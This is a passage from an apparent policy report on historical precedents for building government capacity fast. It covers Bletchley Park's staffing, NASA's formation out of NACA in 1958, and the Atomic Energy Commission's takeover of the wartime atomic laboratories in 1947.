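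Bombe production was slow. In August 1940 Birch reported Turing's claim that ten bombes would be enough to break Enigma and keep it broken, and asked why they could not have ten. A year later they had six. In December 1940 the manufacturer quoted £7,500 for each additional machine, so a dozen would cost as much as a year's pay for 225 junior codebreakers at the top of their scale.

### From 200 people to 9,000

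The staff figures in *Historicising Knowledge-Intensive Organizations* (Grey and Sturdy, 2006) come from the agency's personnel returns. Smith's figures come mostly from a published compilation of the agency's statistics.

| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | About 200 | Grey and Sturdy |
| December 1940 | 674 | Smith |
| Before the split of early 1942 | Perhaps 2,500 | Grey and Sturdy |
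| March 1942 | 1,576 or 1,584 | Grey and Sturdy; Smith |
| December 1942 | 3,116 | Smith |
| December 1943 | 6,864 | Smith |
| End of 1944 | 8,743 | Grey and Sturdy |
| January 1945 | 8,955 | Smith |
| End of the war | 5,781 | Grey and Sturdy |

Staff numbers fell in early 1942 because the diplomatic and commercial sections moved to London. Historians also often give totals above 10,000, depending largely on whom they count as members of the organisation. Besides its outlying stations, Bletchley worked with a separate radio interception service of about 10,000 people.

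About three quarters of the staff were women. Running a bombe around the clock took about ten people, and by the end of the war there were some 200 bombes in Britain. Most operators came from the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as the Wrens. The agency had 159 Wrens in March 1942 and 2,546 in the winter of 1944. Many servicewomen arrived after volunteering for "special duties" at the end of basic training. Women also did much of the clerical and communications work, but few, Clarke among them, became codebreakers or translators.

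Denniston's academic network supplied the people who found the methods, but only a small part of the workforce that applied them to thousands of messages a day. In June 1942, 37 percent of the staff were in uniform, and by January 1945 the armed services supplied 5,599 of the 8,955 people at Bletchley (63 percent).

### The letter to Churchill

By the autumn of 1941 the codebreakers were falling behind because they lacked clerks and typists. Winston Churchill had visited in September and praised their work. On 21 October four of them wrote to him without going through their superiors: Turing and Alexander, who worked on naval Enigma in Hut 8, and Welchman and Stuart Milner-Barry, who worked on army and air force Enigma in Hut 6. Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street himself.

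Turing, Welchman and colleagues (1941) explained in *Letter to Winston Churchill* that they had spent months trying the normal channels. The transcript in The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* shows that they wanted little. They needed about twenty untrained women clerks to restart night work in the punched-card section, because stopping it had delayed the solution of the naval settings by at least twelve hours every day. Hut 6 needed about twenty trained typists because it had been unable to decode all its messages from the Middle East since May. The codebreakers also wanted the Wrens whom officials had promised in July to test results from the bombes, and they warned that the military might soon call up some of their skilled men.

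They suspected that the small size of these requests was part of the problem, since it was hard to convince the officials who allocated labour that a tiny section could be so important. Secrecy probably made this harder, because few of those officials could know what the typists would be typing.

The next day Churchill told his chief military assistant, General Ismay, "Make sure they have all they want on extreme priority". Ismay contacted the Ministry of Labour and the Admiralty. On 18 November he reported that staff were arriving very quickly, although the agency did not yet have everyone it needed. Within four weeks Churchill had largely solved a staff shortage that the agency's managers had been unable to fix for months.

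Denniston lost control of Bletchley soon afterwards. Smith dates the change to February 1942, and Grey and Sturdy to March. Keith Jeffery, the official historian of MI6, links the change directly to the letter, and Christopher Smith adds that quarrels over the scarce bombes also weakened Denniston. He moved to London to run the diplomatic and commercial work, while Travis took over at Bletchley. According to the Bletchley Park museum, Denniston's greatest contributions were perhaps recruiting from the universities and being willing to let able people lead regardless of seniority. However, he could not get the codebreakers enough support staff.

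### A factory with a common room

Travis replaced several section heads, including Turing, who had brilliant ideas but managed people badly. The agency also set up a committee to share out time on the bombes, which Hut 6 and Hut 8 had been competing for since 1940. The agency had by then outgrown its old network of friends as a source of staff, but Christopher Grey, an organisation theorist, thinks the committee succeeded partly because many of its members had been friends before the war.

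The historian Jon Agar describes Bletchley in 1944 as an industrial enterprise, with a detailed division of labour and machines wherever work piled up. Senior managers themselves decided that communications work was so dull that they had to introduce "factory methods". The punched-card section had about 300 machine operators and 100 technicians, and its records helped the codebreakers find phrases to try on the bombes. By July 1944 the administrators were serving more than 30,000 meals a week and had found lodgings for about 4,000 people, while the armed services housed another 4,000.

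In *Decoding Organization*, Grey agrees that a more factory-like organisation emerged between 1940 and 1942, but he thinks some of the earlier organisation survived. Codebreakers and translators kept much of the freedom of a university common room, while machine operators worked to a strict routine. Civilians and members of each armed service also remained under different rules. In a 1943 memorandum, de Grey joked that anyone who proposed such an arrangement would be sent to "take a rest cure in an asylum", then pointed out that it had worked. In *The Hidden History of Bletchley Park*, Smith puts more weight on regimentation and considers the wartime agency a fairly typical institution of its time. Grey's account fits the evidence better, because both ways of working existed at the site until the end of the war.

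Success also depended on keeping up with German changes to Enigma. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its submarines, which multiplied the number of rotor positions by 26. Finding a single day's settings could now take one bombe 150 days. All twelve of Bletchley's bombes together would have needed about two weeks, leaving none for other Enigma work. The codebreakers did not break the cipher again until December. Faster bombes arrived during 1943, and at the end of that year the Allies had 95 four-rotor bombes. The US Navy's codebreaking organisation had built 75 of them.

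### How good was the method?

Personal recommendation quickly found Turing, Welchman, Clarke and Hinsley, but it is harder to say how many equally good people it missed. Denniston rarely wrote to universities other than Oxford and Cambridge. He distrusted the University of London after it sent three or four candidates he thought unsatisfactory. In 1938 he did not approach the women's colleges about one post because he already had a woman in mind for it. The agency rejected a man of 33 as too old in 1937. The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection* notes that such recruitment made the staff more upper class than the population.

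The agency widened its search only when it had to, after the government extended conscription in December 1941. Recruiters then turned to other universities, the armed forces and the civil service. Some codebreakers had been recruited after a conversation over drinks, but for technicians the recruiters relied less on acquaintance and more on evidence of skill. One air force electrician sat a difficult exam, and a Post Office telephone engineer had to show what he could do with various pieces of equipment.

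One of Bletchley's greatest technical achievements also came from outside the universities. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, led the team that built Colossus, one of the first programmable electronic computers, to attack a more complex German cipher. The team completed the first machine in eleven months. In June 1943, during a dispute over the design of new bombes, Welchman had urged that the influence of Flowers and his superior "must be completely removed". He thought the case for using electronic valves in the bombes was very weak, and he may have been right about that, but Colossus used more than 1,500 valves.

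Recruiters also believed that a gentleman from a good university would keep secrets. Peter Calvocoressi, a senior officer at Bletchley, still argued in 1980 that class explained why the public had learned nothing until 1974. Strict rules and the practice of telling people only about their own work explain the secrecy better than class does. Thousands of clerks, mechanics and machine operators from other backgrounds also kept the secret, while John Cairncross, a Cambridge graduate who worked there as a translator, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union.

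The war gave the agency advantages that an ordinary employer lacks. Many recruits would otherwise have faced conscription, and officials could compel reluctant candidates to attend an interview. Staff accepted unequal pay for the same work, a grievance that managers never resolved, and found it very difficult to leave. Donald Michie, a young codebreaker who later became an AI pioneer, requested a transfer to the North African desert after his father asked whether he had considered active service. A colonel refused, ordered him back to his section and told him not to raise the matter again.

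## Building on existing laboratories: NASA in 1958

Bletchley Park had to recruit nearly all its people from outside government, whereas NASA inherited its initial staff of about 8,000 from NACA, the aeronautics research agency that Vannevar Bush had once chaired. They continued to work in the same laboratories when NASA opened on 1 October 1958. This was a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and only nine weeks after President Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act.

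*An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (Rosholt, 1966) is the fullest account of the change. Rosholt worked under a NASA contract and asked about 90 participants to comment on his draft, so the book is more reliable on dates, numbers and procedures than on whether NASA's leaders made good decisions.

### Why the government chose NACA

NACA began in 1915 with $5,000 and one clerk. By 1958 it had facilities worth about $300 million. Its three main laboratories were Langley in Virginia (3,200 staff), Lewis in Cleveland (2,700), and Ames in California (1,450). It also ran a high-speed flight station in the California desert and a small rocket range on the Virginia coast. It mostly did research on aircraft, but it had also helped design missile nose cones and the X-15, a rocket plane meant to reach the edge of space.

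The agency, which wanted the new space role, claimed that almost half of its effort was already related to space when Sputnik went up. That share came to less than $35 million a year, and the agency did not explain how it had calculated it.

NACA's director, Hugh Dryden, had realised that it would lose many of its best people if another agency took over space work. In December 1957 he invited NACA's likely future managers to dinner in Washington, leaving out their immediate superiors so that the guests could speak freely. Most wanted NACA to move into space work. Dryden then proposed that NACA share the work with the military and the country's scientific bodies, but the White House preferred one civilian agency under one head.

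On 5 March 1958 Eisenhower approved a plan to build that agency around NACA. His advisers had considered several alternatives, but thought the Department of Defense was too absorbed in missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission's technology was too far from spaceflight, and a new department of science would take too long to create. They also noted that NACA had little experience of large development contracts, that most of the country's space expertise was in the military or its contractors, and that NACA could not quickly launch anything that would restore American prestige. Vanguard, the Navy's fairly modest satellite project, cost $110 million, about as much as NACA received in a year.

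Preparation started months before the Act passed. On 2 April Eisenhower sent Congress a draft and told NACA and the Defense Department to begin planning at once. Dryden brought Abe Silverstein, an engineer from the Lewis laboratory, to Washington to plan the first space flights and estimate their cost. A committee of NACA officials had drawn up an organisation chart by May, and other officials discussed which military projects should move to the new agency. Measured from the March decision, NASA took seven months to open, compared with two months from the passage of the Act.

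Eisenhower passed over Dryden for the post of NASA administrator. On 1 August Dryden had told a House committee that he was unwilling to spend large sums on a crash programme with an uncertain result, and some members thought him too cautious. Rosholt suspects it mattered more that Dryden was a nominal Democrat and the president a Republican. After several people had declined the post, Eisenhower chose T. Keith Glennan, president of the Case Institute of Technology and a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission. Dryden became his deputy.

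### The powers in the Space Act

The law abolished NACA and transferred its staff, property and money to NASA after 90 days, or sooner if the new head announced that he was ready. Glennan made that announcement on 25 September.

The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) allowed NASA's Administrator to fill up to 260 scientific, engineering and administrative posts without following the civil service rules on hiring and pay. He could pay up to $19,000 a year, or $21,000 for ten of the posts, when the highest ordinary grade paid $17,500. He could also start new scientists and engineers up to two grades above the usual level.

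At first these posts did more to keep and promote insiders than to attract outsiders. NACA already had 90 similar posts, and the government's chief auditor ruled that they counted towards the 260. By 24 October Glennan had filled 36, 30 of them with people from NACA. The six outsiders included his general counsel, who came from the Air Force, and his head of administration, Albert Siepert, from the National Institutes of Health. Glennan and a salary committee then approved 79 more posts, but they appointed only about a third of the people recommended to them. Rosholt has little doubt that the exemption helped NASA attract and keep able staff, although he doesn't compare NASA with an agency that lacked it. The Civil Service Commission also helped by informally relaxing its rules for a new agency's first three years.

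The Act let Glennan set whatever contract terms he thought appropriate, but in October he announced that NASA would follow the military's purchasing rules. Its likely contractors had known these rules for ten years, so they didn't have to learn a new system. NASA soon found that the detailed regulations, rather than the law behind them, reduced its flexibility.

The Act gave the government ownership of any invention made under a NASA contract unless the agency's head waived the government's rights. The short form of the wartime research contracts had done much the same.

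NASA could keep its research and construction money until it was spent, so delays did not force the agency to return funds at the end of the year. In its first financial year it committed 89 percent of its money and carried over the rest. Congress soon took back some control by requiring a separate law each year to authorise NASA's whole budget, so the agency had to defend its plans before both the space and appropriations committees in each house.

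For four years, the president could also transfer related work from other agencies to NASA. Until the end of 1958, he only had to inform Congress. After that, Congress had 60 days to block a transfer.

### What NASA took from the military

Rosholt's figures show how much of NASA came from elsewhere.

| Date | What NASA received | Previous home | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 1958 | Laboratories and headquarters | NACA | 7,966 |
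| 1 October 1958 | Lunar probes, satellites and engine projects, with more than $100 million | Air Force and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency | None |
| 30 November 1958 | Most of the Vanguard satellite team | Naval Research Laboratory | 148 |
| 28 December 1958 | Scientists who studied the upper atmosphere with rockets | Naval Research Laboratory | 46 |
| 31 December 1958 | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Army | About 2,300, employed by the California Institute of Technology |
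| 1 July 1960 | Wernher von Braun's rocket division | Army | About 4,000 under the transfer plan, plus up to 815 support staff |

The Navy agreed to give up Vanguard, whose team kept using the same buildings while NASA prepared a new centre in Maryland. The Army resisted giving up its rocket division in Huntsville, Alabama. The division, led by von Braun, included engineers who had built the V-2 missile for Germany, and it could design, make and launch a large rocket itself. Without such a group, NASA would have had to depend almost completely on contractors or slowly build up a team of its own.

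On 14 October 1958 Glennan asked for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and about half of von Braun's division. The Army replied that splitting the division would destroy it and that most of its work was for the battlefield. The Army also rallied its supporters in Congress and leaked the request to the *Baltimore Sun*. The Pentagon, which had apparently supported Glennan, changed its position. In December a council chaired by Eisenhower arranged a compromise in which NASA got the laboratory and the Army kept von Braun's whole division but promised to work on NASA's projects.

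A year later the Army had less reason to keep the division. The division's future depended on Saturn, a rocket with eight engines clustered to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and the Army had no military use for one that large. The Defense Department was considering giving Saturn to the Air Force, which had no immediate use for it either. This time the secretary of defense approached Glennan, and Eisenhower approved the transfer of both the rocket and the division on 21 October 1959.

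The move still took more than eight months. Congress was not in session until January, so the 60 days could not begin before then. The House passed a resolution to speed up the move, partly because members feared von Braun's best people would leave for industry. The Senate was busy with a long civil rights debate and did not act. Meanwhile, a group of 24 NASA officials worked out how to replace the accounting, purchasing, security and maintenance that the Army had provided. Rosholt thinks moving a working division in one piece was in many ways harder than starting from scratch.

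### The first flights

The Army and Navy had put satellites into orbit before NASA existed. Von Braun's division and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, for the Army on 31 January 1958, and the Navy followed with a Vanguard satellite on 17 March. NASA built on both achievements, and most of the people responsible later worked for it.

In NASA's first three months, the Army and Air Force attempted four major launches on its behalf, and none fully succeeded. Three carried Pioneer probes meant for the Moon. The first, launched on 11 October, climbed about 114,000 kilometres, less than a third of the way, and fell back. These failures are weak evidence about NASA's competence because the military ran the launches and NASA only helped investigate what went wrong.

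NASA's first complete success was Explorer 6, a scientific satellite launched in August 1959, ten months after the agency opened. In April 1960 the Weather Bureau began to use cloud pictures from the satellite Tiros 1, which was the first time users relied on something NASA had launched. This gives a time to competence of 18 months, but NASA had inherited this project, too, from the Defense Department.

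NASA moved faster on human space flight, where NACA's engineers at Langley already had a design in mind. It approved the project, later called Mercury, on 7 October 1958 and sent draft specifications for the capsule to possible contractors on 21 October. NASA could write these within three weeks of opening because its engineers had already spent months, and in some cases years, on the problem. On 5 November it formally set up the Space Task Group at Langley to run the project. Twelve firms submitted proposals, and NASA chose McDonnell Aircraft in early January 1959.

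Testing the capsule took much longer. In August 1959, about half an hour before a planned test, the escape rocket fired by itself and carried the capsule away while the main rocket stayed on the pad. In July 1960, an Atlas rocket failed about a minute into its flight. That November, a Redstone rocket rose about ten centimetres, shut down and settled back onto the pad, where the capsule's parachutes deployed. A chimpanzee flew in January 1961, but his rocket went too fast, and von Braun's engineers insisted on another test without a passenger. That test succeeded on 24 March. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and Alan Shepard made his fifteen-minute flight on 5 May, 31 months after NASA opened.

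Shepard flew in a capsule that McDonnell had built to NASA's specifications. A modified Army missile launched it, and the Navy recovered him from the sea. Von Braun's division, which had developed the missile, had joined NASA only ten months earlier. NASA contributed the capsule, trained the astronauts and made all these parts work together.

### Keeping enough engineers to buy well

NACA had done almost all of its research itself, but NASA planned from the start to have contractors build most of its hardware, and by the early 1960s about nine-tenths of its money went to them. *The Program Management Concept* identifies the habit of in-house research inherited from NACA as a management problem for Apollo, the programme to land people on the Moon, because the project was too large and the schedule too short for NASA's own laboratories.

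Most of these purchases had no fixed specification and no obvious lowest price. An engineering office described what it wanted and invited qualified firms to propose a design. NASA staff judged each proposal on its quality and on the firm's technical ability and management, then negotiated a contract with the winner. The usual contract paid the firm's costs plus a fixed fee. A firm could overspend without losing money, so NASA needed engineers who could tell whether a delay or an extra cost was reasonable.

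James Webb, who succeeded Glennan in February 1961, wrote in the foreword to Rosholt's history that he and his two most senior colleagues held a formal hearing on every competitively negotiated contract of $5 million or more. The staff who had evaluated the proposals explained their method and findings and answered questions. Webb believed that this kept standards high across the agency and showed him which of his managers had good judgement. He was defending his own system and gave no comparison of results, but the hearings made it difficult for staff to accept a contractor's claims without understanding them.

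Von Braun's centre built the first stages of the early Saturn rockets itself before Chrysler took over production. That experience enabled its engineers to recognise poor work by contractors.

NASA also hired outside engineers to evaluate its plans for Apollo. They worked for Bellcomm, a company created by the Bell telephone system. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that the firm never had more than 200 people but produced useful evaluations of almost every part of the programme, and that its engineers were among the first to argue for landing at a precise spot on the Moon. NASA's own office for human space flight in Washington also grew, from a handful of people in Mercury's early days to 400 by February 1963.

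President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing on 25 May 1961, less than three weeks after Shepard's flight. NASA had $339 million in its first financial year. It spent nearly $6 billion in the year ending in mid-1966, the most in any year of the decade, though *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* notes that its budget had already begun to fall. NASA's staff grew from 8,420 at the end of 1958 to about 36,000 in the mid-1960s, when its contractors employed roughly ten times as many people on its projects.

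### Was 1958 only a reorganisation?

For its first few months, NASA consisted mostly of staff inherited from NACA and the Navy teams. At the end of January 1959 it had 8,450 employees of its own. It had hired 566 people since opening and lost 278, so the inherited staff were equivalent to 97 percent of the total. Nobody could have assembled this workforce and its wind tunnels in nine weeks. Much of this capacity had been built up during an earlier emergency, the Second World War, when NACA grew from 650 people in 1940 to 6,800 in 1945.

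The case that NASA built new capacity rests on what it did with these people. NACA's last full-year budget, $117 million, paid mainly for its own laboratories, whereas about 60 percent of NASA's first-year money was for research and development under contract. NASA's headquarters staff rose from 180 to 301 in four months to manage the new work. The agency had to learn how to run large projects that combined the work of companies, universities and the armed services. Shepard's flight and the later Moon landings are good evidence that it succeeded, but this took years, even though NASA had the best starting resources of any body in this report.

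Building on NACA also caused problems. Its laboratories were used to independence, and its financial controls had become inadequate as spending rose during the 1950s. The committee that planned NASA wanted a chief financial officer who reported directly to the administrator, Glennan. He agreed at first, but Siepert, his choice for head of administration, thought finance should be part of that job, and Glennan gave way. Siepert later accepted that giving finance more attention at this stage might have reduced the problems NASA went on to have. A government that puts a new body inside an old one, as the United States did when it placed its AI institute in an existing standards agency, can get staff and offices immediately, but it also takes on the older body's habits.

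## Moving military laboratories to civilian control: the Atomic Energy Commission

In January 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission received its laboratories from the Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that had built the first atomic bombs, drawing partly on research that OSRD had supported. Unlike the laboratories that NASA took over in 1958, which were in good working order, these had been losing people for more than a year. The war had been over for sixteen months, and the country had no bomb ready to use.

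*Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan 1972) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Commission employed both historians and opened its files to them. They report that it never asked them to change an interpretation, although secrecy rules kept weapon numbers and some design details out of the book. *Hewlett and Duncan 1969*, a note on the book from the research website The President and the Bomb, however, calls Hewlett's histories a "first draft" that officials could modify. *Atomic Shield* mostly takes the point of view of the five commissioners, who had reason to stress how bad things were when they arrived.

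### The fight over the 1946 Act

War Department lawyers drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have put atomic energy under nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator. Military officers could have held these posts, and people who broke the secrecy rules would have faced long prison sentences. Vannevar Bush and James Conant supported the bill. Many scientists from the wartime laboratories feared it would leave research under military control, and some went to Washington to lobby against it. *The New World, 1939-1946* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1962), a review of the official history's first volume, notes that scientists were only then becoming active in policymaking.

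In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill to create a commission of five full-time civilians. Critics objected that it gave the armed forces too little say over their most powerful weapon. Senator Arthur Vandenberg worked out a compromise with Thorfin Hogness, a chemist from Chicago. The commissioners would be civilians, but a Military Liaison Committee would follow the commission's military work and could take its objections to the secretaries of war and the navy.

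President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also let the Commission hire people outside the civil service rules where necessary.

Truman chose David Lilienthal as chairman. Lilienthal was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency, and he told senators he had no scientific background worth mentioning. Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos, was the only scientist among the five commissioners. He took the job because he thought the commission would otherwise have no scientists. The other three were Lewis Strauss, a financier; Sumner Pike, a businessman; and William Waymack, a newspaper editor. Carroll Wilson, Bush's former assistant, became general manager at 36. His only experience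 in private industry was eight months at a company with 150 employees.

### The transfer

On 1 January 1947 the Commission took over facilities in thirteen states. More than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian government employees and 38,000 contractor employees worked there, so contractors employed about 86 percent of the workforce. These were the three largest sites:

| Site | Main work | People | Main operators |
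|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium; reactor research | About 21,000 civilians | Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and Monsanto |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and making weapons | About 8,000 | University of California |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | About 5,600 | General Electric |

Lilienthal told the Army's civilian employees that they would keep their grade and salary, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to one of the Oak Ridge plants. The change was greater for managers. Y-12's *AEC and Oak Ridge Operations* says that the Army had run the project mainly from Oak Ridge, while the Commission planned to run it from Washington through field offices. But at the end of 1946 Wilson had only about a dozen staff of his own, and Army officers continued to run most of the field offices for months. Hewlett and Duncan think the programme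 would have collapsed without them.

The commissioners also started work before the Senate had confirmed them. Senator Kenneth McKellar, who had quarrelled with Lilienthal over jobs at the Tennessee Valley Authority, spent weeks suggesting that he was a communist sympathiser. Senator Robert Taft called Lilienthal too "soft" on communism. The Senate rejected a motion to reopen the nominations by 52 votes to 38 on 3 April, and confirmed all five commissioners and Wilson on 9 April. For more than three months, the commissioners did not know whether they would keep their jobs, and they put off some decisions.

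### What the commissioners found

On the afternoon of the 3 April vote, the commissioners showed Truman a short report on the state of the programme. It had a blank for the number of bombs, which Lilienthal gave aloud. There were probably enough parts for about seven bombs, but none was assembled. The civilian assembly teams had broken up, and the military had not finished training its own.

Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos in 1945. Those who remained worked in decaying temporary buildings, and some of the Commission's advisers considered closing the laboratory or replacing its director, Norris Bradbury. The wartime scientists had made only a few bombs, largely by trial and error. They left thousands of detailed reports, but no production lines or printed operating manuals. Their successors did not know whether they could reproduce the explosive charges exactly, or whether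 charges from 1945 would still work as they had. The Navy's factory in California failed for months before it produced acceptable charges.

At Hanford, long use had made the graphite inside the three reactors swell, which bent the tubes that held the uranium. The Army had shut down the oldest reactor in 1946 and was running the other two at reduced power. The chemical plants recovered plutonium from the used uranium but sent the uranium itself to waste tanks, while the Commission was short of ore. The commissioners' staff warned that all the reactors might fail within a few years. Admiral William Parsons, who had worked on the wartime bomb, visited later and found that the reactors were more likely to deteriorate gradually than to fail suddenly, and might even run indefinitely.

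The uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, by contrast, worked extremely well. Carbide had run the main one since the war, doing the same task with much the same methods. Los Alamos had also kept its operator, but it had lost its leading scientists and lacked a clear purpose. While Congress debated, the Army was reluctant to use its wartime authority to start long-term projects, so it gave the laboratories only modest, short ones.

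The Army had built this capacity in about three years, and much of it decayed within sixteen months of the end of the war. The main problems were the loss of people who knew how to do the work and the lack of decisions about what the remaining staff should do next. The government still owned the buildings and the reports. A government that plans to reorganise a crash programme should keep its specialists employed on definite projects while the legislature decides who will run the programme.

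### Recovery by the spring of 1948

In early April 1947 several advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, went to Los Alamos to answer Bradbury's questions about which weapons to develop. They recommended testing new designs within about a year. On 25 April technicians assembled the first explosive charges from the Navy's new production. Truman approved the tests on 27 June, and by summer fewer people were leaving Los Alamos. Bradbury was giving younger scientists more responsibility, and the Army had just finished the first 300 permanent houses.

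For the Sandstone nuclear tests of April and May 1948, the Commission supplied the weapons and Los Alamos directed the science, but only the armed forces could move nearly 10,000 people and their equipment to Eniwetok, a remote Pacific atoll. The planners also decided to remove about 140 islanders from their homes there. The scientists exploded three devices, all of which worked. The largest yielded 49 kilotons, more than twice the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. The new designs used scarce fissionable material more efficiently, and the military could now plan for a larger stockpile.

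The Commission's first test came fifteen months after it took control and twenty months after Truman signed the Act. Fifteen months is the fairer measure of how quickly it became competent, because the Army ran the laboratories until the transfer. The Commission also inherited a large body of earlier work. By January 1947 Bradbury had already described nine possible improvements to the bombs, but he lacked a decision on which to pursue and enough staff and support to pursue them.

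Hanford took longer. When Walter Williams, the Commission's production chief, visited in July 1947, General Electric had no more than 30 of the estimated 800 technical and advisory staff needed for new construction. It had placed at most 1 percent of the purchase orders for a $100 million project, and existing housing could hold only 5,000 of the 23,000 workers the project would need. In September the Commission sent Carleton Shugg, who had worked in wartime shipbuilding, to manage the site. Two days after he arrived, he demanded that General Electric begin overtime work that same day. The first new reactor did not start until October 1949.

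### Who owned, hired and directed

The Act allowed the Commission to operate everything with its own employees. The Commission kept the Army's system, partly because it had enough problems already and partly because Lilienthal believed in leaving decisions to people on site. The National Academies describe how, under this system, the government built the large new facilities while contractors employed the workers. In these government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, the contractor handled hiring and managed the daily work, while the Commission set the priorities, paid the costs and controlled security.

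The Commission's field managers also had considerable freedom. The manager in New York could negotiate contracts of less than $1 million without consulting Wilson, a generous limit for the time.

The boundary between managing and directing was less clear in practice. In March 1947 scientists at Clinton Laboratories, the research centre at Oak Ridge, were experimenting with enough uranium to start a chain reaction. Williams discovered that they had not sent in the written plan the Army had required since a fatal accident at Los Alamos, and told them to stop. Eugene Wigner, who led the research, replied that the rule had lapsed and that he took orders from Monsanto, the contractor, not from the government's representative. Wigner had to give way, and getting permission to continue took two weeks.

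The government could change operators without rebuilding the site. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946 from DuPont, the chemical company that had built and run it. Some DuPont employees stayed to work for General Electric, so their knowledge was not lost. To get General Electric to take over, the government had to promise it a new atomic laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York. By April 1947 the company wanted $36 million for this laboratory and was keen to develop nuclear power. Wilson limited it to $20 million and told it to put Hanford first.

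Changing operators at Clinton went badly. The Commission wanted a powerful research reactor but could not settle on a site. In April 1947 it decided against Clinton. In May Monsanto, the operator, said it would leave unless Clinton got the reactor, and the Commission agreed. Monsanto then insisted on having the reactor near its own laboratories in Ohio or Missouri, and withdrew when the Commission refused. The University of Chicago agreed to take over but could not find a permanent director, and six candidates turned the job down.

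Meanwhile, rival unions at Carbide's and Monsanto's plants had signed different contracts, and Carbide narrowly avoided a strike that could have damaged the enrichment plant. Carbide offered to run Clinton as well. Just after Christmas, the Commission dropped the University of Chicago in favour of Carbide and moved reactor development to Argonne, its laboratory near Chicago. Wilson and James Fisk, the Commission's head of research, told the scientists, who felt betrayed. Clinton survived, but its staff had spent most of a year without knowing who would run it or what it would do.

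### Advisers and overseers

The General Advisory Committee gave the Commission much of its early technical judgement. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its nine members included Conant, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. All nine had worked on the wartime programme, unlike most of the commissioners and their staff. By the end of March 1947 they had ranked the main tasks, starting with weapons work at Los Alamos and a better way of recovering uranium and plutonium at Hanford. Their advice enabled the Commission to judge the work it was paying for before it had hired enough experts of its own.

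The committee's prestige also made it hard to overrule. Fisk and Wilson wanted to build the research reactor at Clinton, but the commissioners rejected their plan after Conant and Oppenheimer objected. Fisk wondered whether advisers should be able to reverse decisions by the people responsible for operations. Rabi may also have had a conflict of interest, because he was influential at Brookhaven, a new laboratory with which some scientists at Clinton feared a merger.

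The Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces, the Commission's main customer. It included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and often criticised his successors. Its members pointed out real problems, such as the lack of coordination in research on the new recovery process. They also argued for months that the armed forces should hold the finished bombs, ready for immediate use in a crisis. In July 1948 Truman decided to leave the bombs with the Commission.

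In Congress, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the programme. The Act required the Commission to keep the committee fully informed. Its chairman, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, defended Lilienthal's nomination but complained about salaries. The Commission's top lawyer earned $14,000, $4,000 more than an assistant attorney general. Hickenlooper thought the Commission was turning a power meant for exceptional cases into a separate personnel system.

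### Secrecy and loyalty investigations

Secrecy made planning harder. Military officers preparing for a possible war often knew too little about atomic weapons to advise their superiors well. Truman considered one memorandum on production too sensitive for White House files and asked Lilienthal to keep it. Fermi complained that scientists had to write down new ideas in basic physics and get them declassified before discussing them with colleagues. The government refused a Canadian request for a sample of radioactive carbon worth five cents.

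The Act also required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate the Commission's staff, including people who had worked on the bomb throughout the war. The Commission expected each investigation to take four weeks, but they soon took six or more. New technicians at Sandia, the weapons engineering site in New Mexico, could not start secret work until they were cleared, and some could not afford to wait. One employee at Brookhaven was suspended for four months while officials considered the case.

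Two outside lawyers, Archibald Alexander and Robert Finley, reviewed 67 cases in which the FBI had reported damaging information. They concluded that the Commission had done "substantial justice", but recommended written standards and a way to appeal. They expected 74,000 clearances in 1947 and thought about 250 would involve such information. That was only about one in 300, but Lilienthal thought refusing a physicist clearance was like giving them a police record. In March 1947 the commissioners worried about Oppenheimer's file because his brother had been a communist, even though Groves had known this when he appointed Oppenheimer. The Commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954.

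### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

Under the 1946 Act, only the government could own reactors that produced significant amounts of fissionable material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license its reactors.

There was a reasonable case for combining these tasks. In 1954 most of the people who understood reactors worked for the Commission or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have had to recruit from them or depend on their advice. Staff who designed reactors also knew how they could fail. Williams had shown in 1947 that an official responsible for production could still stop an unsafe experiment. Alice Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, credits the Commission with spreading nuclear technology through science, medicine and industry, and the 1954 law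 with making a nuclear industry possible.

The case against this arrangement was that the Commission had a conflict of interest. Its leaders wanted nuclear power to succeed, and strict rules could delay reactors or make them more expensive. Even before there was an industry to regulate, safety could lose out to more urgent work. In 1947 Oppenheimer's committee recommended a study of the dangers of building reactors near cities, but Fisk was in no hurry to appoint anyone to do it. The Joint Committee was a weak check because many of its members were also enthusiastic about nuclear power.

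In 1961 the Commission removed its regulatory staff from the general manager's control, although both still answered to the same commissioners. By the early 1970s critics were attacking its radiation and reactor safety rules as too weak. The Energy Reorganization Act of 11 October 1974 abolished the Commission and divided its work. Research and weapons went to a new energy agency and later to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories now also work on AI. Licensing and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975 with staff who had learned the work at the old Commission.

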